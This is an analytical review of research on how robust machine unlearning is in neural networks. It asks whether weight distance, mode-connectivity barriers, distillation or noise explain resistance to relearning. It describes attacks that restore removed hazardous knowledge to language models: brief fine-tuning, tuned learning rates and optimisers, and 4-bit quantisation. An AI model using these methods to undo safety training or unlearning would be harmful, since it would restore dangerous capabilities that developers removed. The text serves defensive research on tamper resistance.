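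The direction in which a model's weights move can matter far more than the distance. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) added random noise to the weights of Qwen2.5-7B and measured its safety on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. They estimate with 99 per cent confidence that over 90 per cent of random directions leave the score unchanged when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01. Across some 7 billion weights, that is a distance of more than 800. But a short move in the worst direction they could find destroyed every capability they tested. Ten steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples also broke the model's safety training, while its other skills survived. These experiments concern the loss of skills and refusals, not the return of unlearned knowledge, but they make it unlikely that distance alone determines the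 effect of a change to the weights.

A defender would ideally measure the distance to the nearest weights that have the behaviour. Nobody can exhaustively search a space with billions of dimensions, but the distance a successful relearning attack moves the model is a better upper limit than the distance to the original model. If a pruned model is 111 from the original and an attack restores the behaviour after moving it by 2, the nearest such weights are at most 2 away.

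Defenders can also try to increase this distance during unlearning. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025) uses sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which finds the small change to the weights that would do most to undo the unlearning, then trains the model to stay unlearned despite it. Adding SAM to NPO made it more robust on WMDP in that paper's tests. The gain was small when Rosati, Zeng and colleagues attacked an 8-billion-weight Llama model unlearned with and without SAM. At a learning rate of 0.000005, the model took an average of 73 steps to reach 60 per cent accuracy on WMDP's biology questions with SAM, and 66 without it. At 0.00001, it took 43 steps with SAM and 40 without.

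### A barrier on the straight line

A second form of the argument is based on how well blends of two models perform, rather than on how far apart the models are. Blending models with weights $A$ and $B$ gives a model with weights $\alpha A + (1-\alpha)B$. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, these weights move along the straight line from $B$ to $A$. The two models are linearly connected, or have linear mode connectivity, if performance stays high along the whole line. A stretch of poor performance on the line is called a barrier.

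Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, measure the barrier as the highest error on the line minus the average error of its two ends. They test 30 evenly spaced points and count two networks as connected if the barrier is below 2 percentage points. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) instead compares each blend with a weighted average of the losses $\ell$ at the two ends:

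$$\max_{\alpha}\Big[\ell\big(\alpha A + (1-\alpha)B\big) - \alpha\,\ell(A) - (1-\alpha)\,\ell(B)\Big]$$

The choice of definition matters for unlearning. Suppose the original model makes no errors on the forget set, the unlearned model gets half of it wrong, and the error rises evenly as the weights move from the first model to the second. The first definition gives a barrier of 25 percentage points, even though no blend is worse than the unlearned model, while the second gives zero. The two definitions nearly agree on retain data, where both models should do well, so retain data is the better place to look for a barrier.

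*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) concludes that two models use different mechanisms if there is a barrier on the straight line between them, even after allowing for rearrangements that leave their outputs unchanged. Two models use the same mechanism, in the paper's definition, if they are insensitive to the same changes in the input. The researchers trained one image classifier on pictures with a small box whose position indicated the correct label, and another on the same pictures without boxes. The first relied on the box and the second ignored it. There was a barrier between them, even after the researchers reordered the hidden units of one network to match the other.

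Ordinary fine-tuning often leaves a model linearly connected to its starting checkpoint. Lubana and colleagues argue that this is why fine-tuning on clean data can fail to stop a model relying on a misleading cue. An unlearned model that is still linearly connected to the original may likewise retain the original's mechanisms. Lubana and colleagues also developed connectivity-based fine-tuning (CBFT), which creates a barrier by raising the loss halfway between the old and new models while keeping it low at the new one. Siddiqui and colleagues adapted CBFT for unlearning, but in their experiments distance predicted tamper resistance more reliably than barriers did.

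A barrier can also separate two models that do the same thing. Frankle and colleagues took several randomly initialised image classifiers and trained two copies of each on the same data in different orders. Both copies became accurate, but for every network except the smallest, error on the line between them rose to the level of random guessing. The barrier disappeared when the copies shared the first 3 per cent of training for ResNet-20, or the first 20 per cent for the larger ResNet-50. So a barrier between an original model and an unlearned one does not by itself show that the behaviour has gone.

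Training doesn't have to follow a straight line either. Lubana and colleagues easily found curved paths of low loss between the classifier that relied on the box and the one that ignored it. As with distance, an attacker doesn't have to return to the original model, and may find other weights with the behaviour on the near side of the barrier.

### Why a bound in steps is not a bound in cost

The attacker chooses the step size. In the earlier example, raising $h$ from 0.01 to 0.1 cuts the minimum for a distance of 10 from 200 steps to 20. There is a ceiling, because training breaks down when the steps are too large for the curvature of the loss, but the usable range is still wide. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues varied the learning rate in attacks on unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and counted the steps needed to reach 60 per cent on WMDP's biology questions:

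| Unlearning method | Rate 0.000001 | Rate 0.000005 | Rate 0.00001 | Rate 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | not within 510 | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| NPO | not within 510 | 66 | 40 | 46 |
| TAR | not within 510 | 126 | 66 | 66 |

Every attack in a row starts from the same weights, so the parameter distance is the same at each learning rate even though the number of steps differs.

The number of steps needed for recovery also depends on the optimiser. On a model unlearned with another method, ELM, at a learning rate of 0.00001, the common optimiser AdamW took about 26 steps to reach the target. Sophia, which estimates the curvature of the loss, took 60 on average, with wide variation between runs. Muon, which adjusts each matrix's update as a whole, had not reached the target after 765 steps. It reached the target in about 316 steps at five times the learning rate, so a slow result may only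 mean that the attacker chose unsuitable settings.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues therefore define recovery time for a specific attack, including the weights the attacker trains, the optimiser, the step-size rule and any random sampling of data. The recovery time guaranteed against a whole family of attacks can be no longer than that of the fastest one. They also count training steps separately from the work of preparing the model, because an attacker can sometimes speed up training by first rescaling the weights without changing the model's outputs.

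Even an accurate count of steps doesn't establish how much computation or time an attack takes. A step on a thousand documents requires about a thousand times as much computation as a step on one document of the same length, and a step on a large model requires more than one on a small model. An attacker with more computing power can also finish the same number of steps sooner. Lee and colleagues partly address this by running each attack at several learning rates and reporting the strongest recovery at each number of steps.

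## Image-classifier experiments that found distance predictive

The main evidence that distance predicts robustness comes from experiments on small image classifiers. Siddiqui and colleagues chose classifiers because it is hard to say what a language model should forget. For example, a developer who wants to remove knowledge of bioweapons but keep general biology cannot list exactly which training documents to exclude or which answers the model should still give. With a classifier, the researchers could choose 500 training images, retrain a model without them in about three hours, and compare each unlearned model with the retrained one.

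### The models, the images and the methods

They used ResNet-18, a network with about 11 million weights, and CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. After 300 epochs of ordinary training, they ran each unlearning method for 100 epochs. They then attacked the result by fine-tuning it for 10 epochs on the whole retain set plus 0, 10 or 100 of the forgotten images, and measured recovery on forgotten images that none of the attacks had used. The 500 forgotten images all came from the "airplane" class in one version of the experiment and from any of the ten classes in another.

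The choice of images matters because a classifier can label most photographs of aeroplanes correctly without having been trained on them. The retrained model was almost perfect on typical aeroplane images and on a random selection, which was mostly typical images. High accuracy on such images after an attack is therefore not evidence that a model has retained information about them. Low accuracy isn't evidence of good unlearning either. One method, random relabelling, made the classifier fail on typical images, which left its accuracy further from the retrained model's than if no unlearning had been attempted.

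The researchers therefore chose the most atypical images, using published scores of how consistently models classify each one. The retrained model got slightly fewer than half of the atypical airplanes right. If an unlearned model scores nearly 100 per cent on these images after an attack that didn't include them, it is almost certainly using something it learned from them before the unlearning.

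The study compared nine existing unlearning methods with three new ones. These are the existing methods:

| Method | What it does |
|---|---|
| SCRUB | Pushes the outputs away from the original model's on the forget set and keeps them close on the retain set |
| NegGrad+ | Alternates between raising the error on the forget set and lowering it on the retain set |
| Circuit breakers | Pushes the internal representations of forget-set images away from the original model's |
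| Random relabelling | Trains on the forget set with a new random label for each image at every step |
| SSD | Shrinks weights that matter for the forget set, then fine-tunes on the retain set |
| Weight-decay fine-tuning | Fine-tunes on the retain set while steadily shrinking the weights |
| L1-Sparse | Fine-tunes on the retain set with a penalty on the L1 norm of the weights |
| Weight Attenuation | Halves every weight, then fine-tunes on the retain set |
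| Weight Dropout | Sets a random fifth of the weights to zero, then fine-tunes on the retain set |

Siddiqui and colleagues' own name for weight-decay fine-tuning is "Catastrophic Forgetting", which elsewhere means any loss of old skills during new training.

### Recovery from retain data alone

SCRUB, circuit breakers and random relabelling appeared to work at first, lowering accuracy on the atypical airplanes to around 50 per cent, close to the retrained model's. But fine-tuning on the retain set, which contained none of the forgotten images, raised accuracy to nearly 100 per cent. The same fine-tuning barely changed the retrained model's accuracy.

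This comparison rules out the possibility that the retain set simply taught the classifier to recognise odd-looking aeroplanes. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri, 2026) uses the same control for classifiers made to forget a whole class.

When the forgotten images came from all ten classes, many methods again recovered to nearly 100 per cent accuracy, while the retrained model stayed very low. The methods differed more in this version but ranked in the same order. In the airplane version, adding 100 forgotten images to the attack slightly raised the retrained model's accuracy on the other airplanes. It had no such effect in the ten-class version, presumably because an unusual photograph of a frog is little help in classifying an unusual photograph of a truck.

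The attack worked less well on the SCRUB model when the researchers replaced the retain set with images the model had never seen, either CIFAR-10's test images or heavily compressed copies of them. The difference was largest when the attack included few or no forgotten images. This is probably because the original weights already fitted the retain set very well, so training on it again pulls the model back towards those weights. That would fit the idea that these models had not moved far.

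A common privacy test, the membership-inference attack, would not have revealed the problem. The attack tries to tell whether an image was in a model's training data. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, and the attack's accuracy was 52.2 per cent on the retrained model, 51.6 on SCRUB and 55.0 on circuit breakers. Of the methods that recovered almost completely, only random relabelling gave a much higher score, at 94.8 per cent. Siddiqui and colleagues used a simple version of the attack and accept that a better one might detect more.

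### Comparing distances

The researchers then computed the L2 distance from the original classifier to each unlearned one, leaving out the running averages in the normalisation layers. SCRUB, circuit breakers and random relabelling had moved the weights only a little. L1-Sparse and weight-decay fine-tuning, which both directly penalise the size of the weights, had moved them further and resisted the attack better. Fine-tuning on the retain set without either penalty did not make the classifier forget at all.

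This comparison is by eye, because Siddiqui and colleagues give the distances only in a chart with a logarithmic scale and the recoveries in separate scatter plots. They report no correlation coefficient in the paper or its appendices. They ran each experiment once and give no error bars, arguing that the vulnerability is stable and the differences are already large. That is reasonable for the contrast between SCRUB and the most resistant methods, which differ by tens of percentage points, but less so for the order of the methods in between.

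There are also only twelve methods, and some are very similar. Weight-decay fine-tuning and L1-Sparse, for instance, differ mainly in which norm they penalise. The data show that methods with large distances resisted better as a group than methods with small ones, but not how much resistance increases with distance, or whether distance predicts resistance within either group.

The study's other measure was linear mode connectivity. The researchers blended the running averages along with the weights. They found a barrier between the original and retrained models, even though both had started from the same random weights, but none between the original and SCRUB models. They also report barriers for L1-Sparse and weight-decay fine-tuning, but their published plots cover neither method.

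Some of the fall in accuracy at these barriers could come from the normalisation layers. A blend of two models' running averages generally differs from the blended network's average activity, so these layers may rescale the activity wrongly.

### Creating distance or a barrier on purpose

If distance makes a model resistant, moving it further should make it more resistant. Siddiqui and colleagues designed two methods to test this and adapted a third that creates a barrier.

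Weight Distortion adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight, then fine-tunes on the retain set to repair the damage. In a model with 11 million weights, the noise alone moves the model a distance of about 66.

Weight Dist Reg makes distance part of the training objective. If $\theta_0$ is the original model and $\ell_R$ the error on the retain set, the method minimises

$$\ell_R(\theta) - \lambda\|\theta - \theta_0\|_2$$

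where $\lambda$ sets how much the distance counts. Training therefore pushes the weights as far from the original as it can without losing too much accuracy on the retain set.

The third method is Lubana and colleagues' connectivity-based fine-tuning (CBFT). The version adapted for unlearning minimises

$$\ell_R(\theta) - 0.001\,\ell_{R,F}\!\left(\frac{\theta + \theta_0}{2}\right)$$

The second term is the error at the halfway point on the retain and forget data combined. The researchers ignored this term whenever the halfway error exceeded 50, to keep it from growing without limit.

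Weight Distortion and Weight Dist Reg produced the two largest distances in the study and resisted relearning significantly better than the earlier methods. CBFT produced the largest barrier but only a small distance, and it resisted relearning less than either. The researchers suspect that CBFT did worse because it affects the weights only indirectly, through the model's outputs.

They prefer distance to connectivity as a predictor because of CBFT. For the other methods they discuss, the two measures tend to agree. SCRUB has a small distance and no barrier, while weight-decay fine-tuning has a larger distance and, by their account, a barrier. These methods therefore can't show which measure matters. The measures disagree for CBFT, and its result favours distance. However, CBFT is a single method at a single setting, and its result changed on another dataset, as described below.

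The researchers also applied the new methods as a second stage, after SCRUB or circuit breakers had unlearned the images. Both Weight Dist Reg and CBFT could make these models substantially more resistant, so a barrier does seem somewhat useful. TAR, which trains a model against simulated attacks and was designed for this role, did not add any resistance. After Weight Distortion, a second stage made little difference because the model was already fairly resistant.

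### Resistance after one epoch and after a hundred

The study's most detailed figures come from varying the length of unlearning. The table gives accuracy on the forgotten airplanes before and after an attack with retain data alone:

| Unlearning epochs | Weight-decay fine-tuning: before | After | Weight Distortion: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 43.5% | 61.1% |
| 3 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 49.0% | 61.7% |
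| 10 | 94.5% | 99.3% | 52.8% | 61.4% |
| 30 | 77.8% | 93.6% | 53.3% | 60.7% |
| 50 | 60.0% | 82.2% | 50.5% | 59.6% |
| 100 | 41.8% | 66.1% | 45.8% | 58.6% |

Siddiqui and colleagues do not give distances for these models, but the training settings put rough limits on them. If unlearning used the same optimiser and batch size as pretraining, one epoch was about 390 steps, each of which moved a weight by roughly 0.00001 at most. One epoch of weight-decay fine-tuning could therefore move the model no further than about 13. Weight Distortion first moves the model 66, and one epoch of repair could bring it no closer than about 53. The Weight Distortion model, which moved further, had forgotten more before the attack and still had far lower accuracy after it, as the distance hypothesis predicts.

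The first rows are a weak test of resistance because weight-decay fine-tuning had not yet removed anything for the attack to restore. In the later rows, the attack restored about 71 per cent of the accuracy that unlearning had removed after 30 epochs of unlearning, 55 per cent after 50 epochs and 42 per cent after 100. Longer unlearning with this method therefore made recovery less complete, and it probably also moved the weights further. This is better evidence than a comparison between unrelated methods, but distance was not the only thing that changed, since test accuracy before the attack also fell from 91.7 per cent at 30 epochs to 88.2 per cent at 100.

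Weight Distortion needed hardly any repair to become resistant. An epoch of unlearning took about a minute and a half, compared with three hours for retraining, so the method would be practical if it kept enough accuracy. The other results used 100 epochs of unlearning, which took about two and a half hours and saved very little time compared with retraining.

None of these models meets the study's standard for tamper resistance, which is to score no higher than the retrained model after the same attack. The retrained model stayed just below 50 per cent, while the lowest score in the table is 58.6. Some of that gap may come from general repair rather than recovered memory, because the attack trains on 49,500 ordinary images. It raised the test accuracy of the 100-epoch Weight Distortion model from 86.0 to 89.6 per cent, and a better classifier would be expected to recognise a few more unusual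 aeroplanes.

### Repetitions on other models and images

Siddiqui and colleagues describe their findings as consistent across models and datasets, but they charted distance only for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Their repetitions with other models or datasets show again that SCRUB-like methods are easy to reverse, but don't test whether distance predicts which methods will resist an attack.

The first repetition used ResNet-34, which has about 21 million weights. The researchers kept the settings they had chosen for ResNet-18, and Weight Dist Reg, previously their most competitive method, became easy to reverse. Its accuracy was higher than before on both test and forgotten images, so they suspect that the settings were wrong for the larger network. The reward may have been too weak to move the model far. That would support the distance hypothesis, but they would have to measure the distance to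 confirm it. The same appendix later contradicts this account by listing Weight Dist Reg among the highly robust methods, where the researchers may have meant Weight Distortion.

On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of 500 training images each, they removed only 50 images, a tenth of the "apple" class. The methods varied more than on the airplanes, and CBFT, which had resisted poorly on CIFAR-10, now showed significant resistance. If CBFT again moved the weights only a little, this result counts against choosing distance over connectivity as the predictor of resistance.

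The last repetition used Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, and tested three unlearning methods. These are the accuracies on the forgotten images:

| Model | Before attack | After attack with retain data alone | After attack with 10 forgotten images added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 67.5% | 63.5% | 64.2% |
| SCRUB | 85.7% | 93.4% | 94.2% |
| Weight Distortion | 74.0% | 78.9% | 81.1% |
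| Weight Dist Reg | 84.4% | 73.9% | 75.8% |

SCRUB and Weight Dist Reg had almost the same score before the attack, but were about 20 points apart after it. Neither had forgotten much before the attack, since both scored about 17 points above the retrained model. After the attack, Weight Dist Reg still scored 10 points above the retrained model. The paper's text gives the retrained model's score after the attack as close to 50 per cent, but its table gives 63.5 per cent.

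The researchers also seem to have scored these models on only 77 forgotten images, since all four accuracies in the "before" column are multiples of 1/77. With so few images, each one changes the accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and chance could easily shift a score by 5. The gap between SCRUB and Weight Dist Reg is probably real, but the gap between the two new methods may be due to chance.

Results from image generators are another reason to be careful about generalising from one dataset. *UNO* (2025) compared unlearned generators with retrained ones after 50 steps of relearning from 20 examples. Every unlearned model produced less of the forgotten class than the retrained model on MNIST (handwritten digits), but more on CelebA (celebrity faces). Each figure came from a single run, but the direction was the same for all the methods on each dataset.

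### What else changed along with distance

The methods that moved the weights furthest also unlearned in a different way from the others. SCRUB, NegGrad+, circuit breakers and random relabelling all train on the forget set to suppress the right answers. Weight Distortion, Weight Dist Reg, weight-decay fine-tuning and L1-Sparse disturb or shrink the whole network while training it only on the retain set, which makes them a partial version of retraining from scratch. This difference could explain their resistance without giving distance any special role. Overwriting what the network had learned and rebuilding it from the retain set would leave less to recover, and would move the weights a long way as a by-product.

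The noise in Weight Distortion was probably about as large as the weights it disturbed, because under a common rule for choosing random starting weights, the largest layers of a ResNet-18 begin with a standard deviation of about 0.02. The noise moved the model a long way but also destroyed much of what the weights had stored, so the experiment can't separate the effect of distance from the effect of that damage.

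Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that the methods that resisted the attack best also had the lowest test accuracy, which they call a fundamental tension. After the attack on the 100-epoch models, Weight Distortion had a test accuracy of 89.6 per cent, against 92.8 for weight-decay fine-tuning. This complicates the comparison, because a classifier that is worse in general will usually get fewer atypical images right, whether or not it remembers them. A fairer test would compare models with the same test accuracy at different distances, ideally produced by the same method, but the study doesn't include one.

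The attack may also have made distant models look more robust than they were. The researchers always used a learning rate of 0.00001, a tenth of the rate used in pretraining. At that rate, 10 epochs could move each weight by at most about 0.04, and only if every step went in the same direction. The noise in Weight Distortion had a typical size of 0.02, so the attack had little chance of reversing it. Accuracy on the forgotten images barely changed during attacks on the most stable models, which the researchers take as a sign that more training might not help. But training for longer at a low rate doesn't show what a higher rate would do, and recovery in language models can depend heavily on the learning rate.

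Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, use similar ingredients but explain them differently. At every step, their method shrinks the weights slightly, mixes in fresh random noise, lowers the error on the retain set and raises it on the forget set. They report strong resistance to relearning in both classifiers and image generators. To measure it, they add up how far the error on the forget set stays above its final level during relearning. For a convex loss, which has a single valley, they prove that this total is at most

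$$\frac{\lambda_{\max}}{\lambda_{\min}}\big(\ell_F(\theta_u) - \ell_F(\theta^*)\big)$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ are the steepest and shallowest curvatures of the forget-set loss $\ell_F$ at the unlearned weights $\theta_u$, and $\theta^*$ are the weights that fit the forget set best. Gradient descent is slow when the ratio of these curvatures, called the condition number, is large. Distance does not appear in the formula. On this account, noise and weight decay slow relearning by changing the shape of the loss around the model, regardless of where the original weights are. The proof does not establish this for real networks, because their losses are not convex and an upper limit on the delay doesn't guarantee any delay. But the account is a plausible alternative interpretation of Siddiqui and colleagues' interventions.

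The classifiers are also much smaller than language models. Llama-3.2-1B has about a hundred times as many weights as ResNet-18. Developers usually want a language model to lose facts or skills that appear in many documents, whereas the classifiers had to forget 500 individual photographs. Siddiqui and colleagues found that rounding the weights did not bring back forgotten images, although it can bring back forgotten text in language models. Chen and colleagues later tested distance directly on language models.

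## Experiments that add noise, retrain from random weights or round the weights

In Siddiqui and colleagues' study, the classifiers that best resisted relearning came from methods such as Weight Distortion, which adds noise to all of a network's weights and then trains it further to repair the damage. Lee and colleagues did something similar with language models, but to study distillation rather than parameter distance. Other researchers found that simply rounding the weights of unlearned language models could bring back forgotten text.

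### Two students with one teacher

Distillation trains one model, the student, to copy the output probabilities of another, the teacher. At each point in a text, the teacher gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. Developers often use this to make a small model behave like a larger one. The student learns only from the teacher's outputs, so it has no direct access to anything in the teacher's weights that those outputs don't show.

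Lee and colleagues used distillation to make two students, a bilingual model and a model with random weights, behave like a teacher that had not learned Korean. The teacher had trained on about a billion tokens of English, and the bilingual student on about a billion tokens each of English and Korean. Both students were trained to match the teacher's outputs on the same mixture of text, at the same learning rate. The arithmetic version of the experiment used models with 300 million weights and 1,000 steps of distillation.

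The relearning test then used either about 8 million tokens of Korean or 2 million tokens of arithmetic mixed with English. In both, the student that started from the original weights recovered the skill quickly, while the other learned it about as slowly as the teacher. The order was the same at all ten learning rates, from 0.000001 to 0.001, but the paper shows recovery only as curves, so the gap is hard to measure.

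Both students had the same amount of retraining, so that can't explain this result. They also had far more retraining than an unlearned model normally gets. The language students trained on about 2 billion tokens at a peak learning rate of 0.0004, the same rate used in pretraining and 40 times the 0.00001 common in unlearning benchmarks.

The student that kept its Korean may therefore have moved a long way. At the stated batch size, one pass through the text takes at least about 1,500 steps. Even in random directions, that many steps would move a model with 100 million weights a distance of roughly 100 from its starting point. This is only an estimate from the training settings, but if it is about right, a large displacement was not enough to remove the skill.

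### Distilling an unlearned model

A developer who wants to remove a skill doesn't usually have a teacher model that never learned it. So Lee and colleagues made a substitute by applying an ordinary unlearning method to the original model, then distilled the result into a student with random weights. For the unlearning step, they tried GradDiff, RMU and MaxEnt, which trains the model to give every token equal probability on forget data.

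Ten steps of MaxEnt were enough to hide the skill, cutting accuracy on multiplication and division from 87 to 1 per cent, while accuracy on addition and subtraction fell from 87.5 to 79.5 per cent. Fine-tuning quickly reversed this kind of unlearning. The distilled students relearned the skill much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained from scratch on filtered data.

RMU gave a weaker result in arithmetic. The RMU teacher still got 6.8 per cent of the multiplication and division problems right, compared with 1.3 per cent for the MaxEnt teacher, and it got only 62 per cent of the addition and subtraction problems right. Its student resisted relearning better than the RMU teacher did, but less well than the students of the other two teachers. All three students started from new random weights, so they were probably at similar distances from the original model. The difference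 in resistance is therefore more likely to come from what they learned from their teachers' outputs than from distance.

### UNDO

Training a student from random weights costs about as much as pretraining. Lee and colleagues designed a cheaper method, UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which damages the existing weights without replacing them completely. It has three steps:

1. Apply an ordinary unlearning method to get a suppressed model with weights $\theta_s$.
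2. Make a copy, shrink all its weights and add random noise.
3. Distil the suppressed model into the damaged copy until the copy has recovered at least 95 per cent of the suppressed model's performance on retained skills, or has gone through the pretraining data once.

The formula for the damaged copy is

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_s + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is a set of random numbers on the scale used to initialise a new network. The mixing coefficient $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1 and sets the fraction of each old weight to replace, while the noise scale $\beta$ scales $N$. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, each weight keeps 40 per cent of its value and gains noise at 6 per cent of the usual initial scale. Setting both to 1 gives a new random network.

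The researchers varied $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.8 with $\beta$ fixed at 0.1 and repeated each run with five random seeds. They measured resistance on a scale where 0 is the suppressed model's performance after an attack and 1 is that of a model trained from scratch on filtered data:

$$\frac{P_{\text{UNDO}} - P_{\text{suppressed}}}{P_{\text{filtered}} - P_{\text{suppressed}}}$$

Resistance and the number of repair steps rose with $\alpha$. In the language task, even $\alpha = 0.2$ made relearning noticeably slower, and resistance rose roughly in proportion to the computation used. In arithmetic, the gain was not meaningful until $\alpha$ reached about 0.55. At $\alpha = 0.6$, the repair used about 35 per cent of the pretraining data in the language task and 20 per cent in arithmetic. The strongest versions of UNDO matched the filtered model's resistance with 60 to 80 per cent of its computation.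 They needed labels for only about 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires a developer to check all of it.

Lee and colleagues compared UNDO with several other methods after attacks of 40 and 500 steps. The other methods included the sharpness-aware method SAM; RepNoise, which adds noise to a model's internal representations; and UNDIAL, which uses distillation without damaging the weights first. UNDO resisted the attacks best in both tasks.

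The results were less impressive on Gemma-2-2B, a public model from Google with about 2 billion weights. Google had trained it on 2 trillion tokens, and the researchers could afford to repair it with only 300 million, or 0.015 per cent as many. They measured its general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25 per cent:

| $\alpha$ (with $\beta = 0$) | MMLU score after repair |
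|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

They therefore used $\alpha = 0.25$ for their tests on WMDP. UNDO slowed relearning of both the biology and the cybersecurity material, but other methods offered a similar trade-off between resistance and general knowledge. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the short repair and expect a developer with the full pretraining data to do better. That is plausible given the smaller experiments, but they haven't shown it on a model of this size.

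Damaging the weights can also help an attacker. Some of the WMDP attacks shrank the weights by 5 per cent and added noise before fine-tuning. RepNoise resisted these attacks less well than others, so testing it only with ordinary fine-tuning would have overstated its resistance.

### Distance, damage or retraining?

Lee and colleagues report how well their models performed and how much training they needed, but not how far the weights moved. The UNDO formula does give the distance between the suppressed model and the damaged copy:

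$$\|\theta_{\text{damaged}} - \theta_s\|_2 = \alpha\,\|\beta N - \theta_s\|_2$$

Without noise, the relative distance is exactly $\alpha$, so raising $\alpha$ deliberately moves the model further. Resistance rises with $\alpha$, as the distance hypothesis predicts. However, distillation then moves the weights again by an unknown amount, so the final distances could be quite different.

The effect of $\beta$ fits the hypothesis less well. If $N$ and the trained weights have about the same norm, the damaged copy is at a relative distance of about 0.71 ($0.5 \times \sqrt{2}$) with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, and about 0.70 with $\alpha = 0.7$ and $\beta = 0.05$. If distance at this stage determined resistance, the two copies should resist about equally well. The researchers tested all combinations of four values of each setting, including these two combinations, and found that resistance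 depended much more on $\alpha$ than on $\beta$. A $\beta$ of 1 usually worked no better than a much smaller value, although it moved the weights further.

Shrinking the weights does not by itself destroy what they stored, so that cannot be why $\alpha$ matters. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.25 with no noise multiplies every weight by 0.75, so dividing every weight by 0.75 restores the suppressed model, apart from tiny rounding errors. UNDO with these settings still made Gemma-2-2B more resistant, so the lasting change must have come from the distillation that followed.

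Distillation wasn't sufficient either, because the student that started from intact bilingual weights was fully distilled and still relearned Korean quickly. The best explanation is that robust removal needs both damage severe enough that the student must rebuild its skills, and distillation from a teacher that doesn't demonstrate the unwanted skill. On this account, the distance the weights move is a by-product of the rebuilding.

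The experiments can't separate the effects of distance, disruption and length of repair, because a larger $\alpha$ increases all three. A better test would fix the number of distillation steps and compare models that ended at the same distance after different kinds of damage. The amount of damage required seems to depend on the skill, since an $\alpha$ of 0.2 made a difference for Korean but not for multiplication.

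### How rounding can cancel a weight change

Quantisation stores a model's weights at low precision to save memory. A 4-bit format allows only 16 values for each weight, so software divides the weights into blocks and chooses a step size $q$ for each block. In the simplest method, the step depends on the largest weight in the block and the number of bits $b$:

$$q = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{\,b-1}}, \qquad Q(w) = q \cdot \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{q}\right)$$

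If the largest weight in a block is 0.08, the rounding step is 0.01 at 4 bits and 0.000625 at 8 bits. If unlearning raises a weight in that block from 0.023 to 0.0235, both values round to 0.02 at 4 bits, so the change vanishes. At 8 bits, they round to 0.023125 and 0.02375, so a change remains.

The change vanishes at 4 bits because 0.0235 is below 0.025, the boundary at which weights round up to 0.03. A weight of exactly 0.02 would have to rise by 0.005, or half a step, to reach that boundary, while a weight of 0.0249 would have to rise by only 0.0001. Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) state in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* that an update survives in a given weight if and only if it moves that weight across a rounding boundary.

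### The 2024 finding

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested this on MUSE, a benchmark that asks models to forget BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. They combined gradient ascent and NPO with two ways of protecting utility. One trains normally on the retain set, and the other penalises changes to the model's output probabilities on that set. The table gives their scores for reciting the novels, where 100 means that the model's continuation matches the book perfectly:

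| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | not given | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent with retain training | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent with output penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO with retain training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO with output penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

Rounding to 8 bits changed very little. Rounding to 4 bits brought back most of the text for three of the four methods, without any further training. More elaborate ways of rounding to 4 bits, which use sample text to reduce rounding errors, gave similar results on the news articles.

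Zhang and colleagues report that, across the methods that protected utility, models at full precision kept an average of 21 per cent of the knowledge they were meant to forget, rising to 83 per cent after 4-bit rounding. These percentages depend on the baseline. For gradient ascent with the output penalty, they describe the score of 75.6 as about 89 per cent, which is its share of the rounded original model's score of 85.3. Its share of the unrounded original's 99.8 is 76 per cent.

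The same choice explains a lower figure in a later paper. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that unlearned models kept about 13 per cent of their knowledge of the news articles at full precision and 54 per cent at 4 bits. Averaging the four methods' recitation scores and dividing by the unrounded original's 58.4 reproduces both percentages. Dividing the 4-bit average by the rounded original's 34.2 would give 92 per cent. The paper's baseline scores are identical to Zhang and colleagues', so it isn't an independent replication.

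Zhang and colleagues argue that unlearning changes the weights so little that they round to nearly the same values as the original model's. The scores on retained knowledge support this explanation. Rounding normally makes a model worse, and it lowered the original model's score on retained news from 55.2 to 48.2. But it raised the score of the model unlearned by gradient ascent with retain training from 34.2 to 47.7, close to the rounded original's score. Rounding seems to have reversed both the forgetting and the side effects of unlearning.

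They also tested a remedy, SURE, which uses higher learning rates but trains only the parts of the network most relevant to the forget set. With SURE, 4-bit rounding no longer raised recitation scores on the novels for any of the four methods. But the larger updates could also harm performance on other tasks. Gradient ascent with retain training already left the model reciting nothing at full precision, and adding SURE reduced the model's score on a truthfulness test from 35.1 to 0.2.

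### Small changes and total distance

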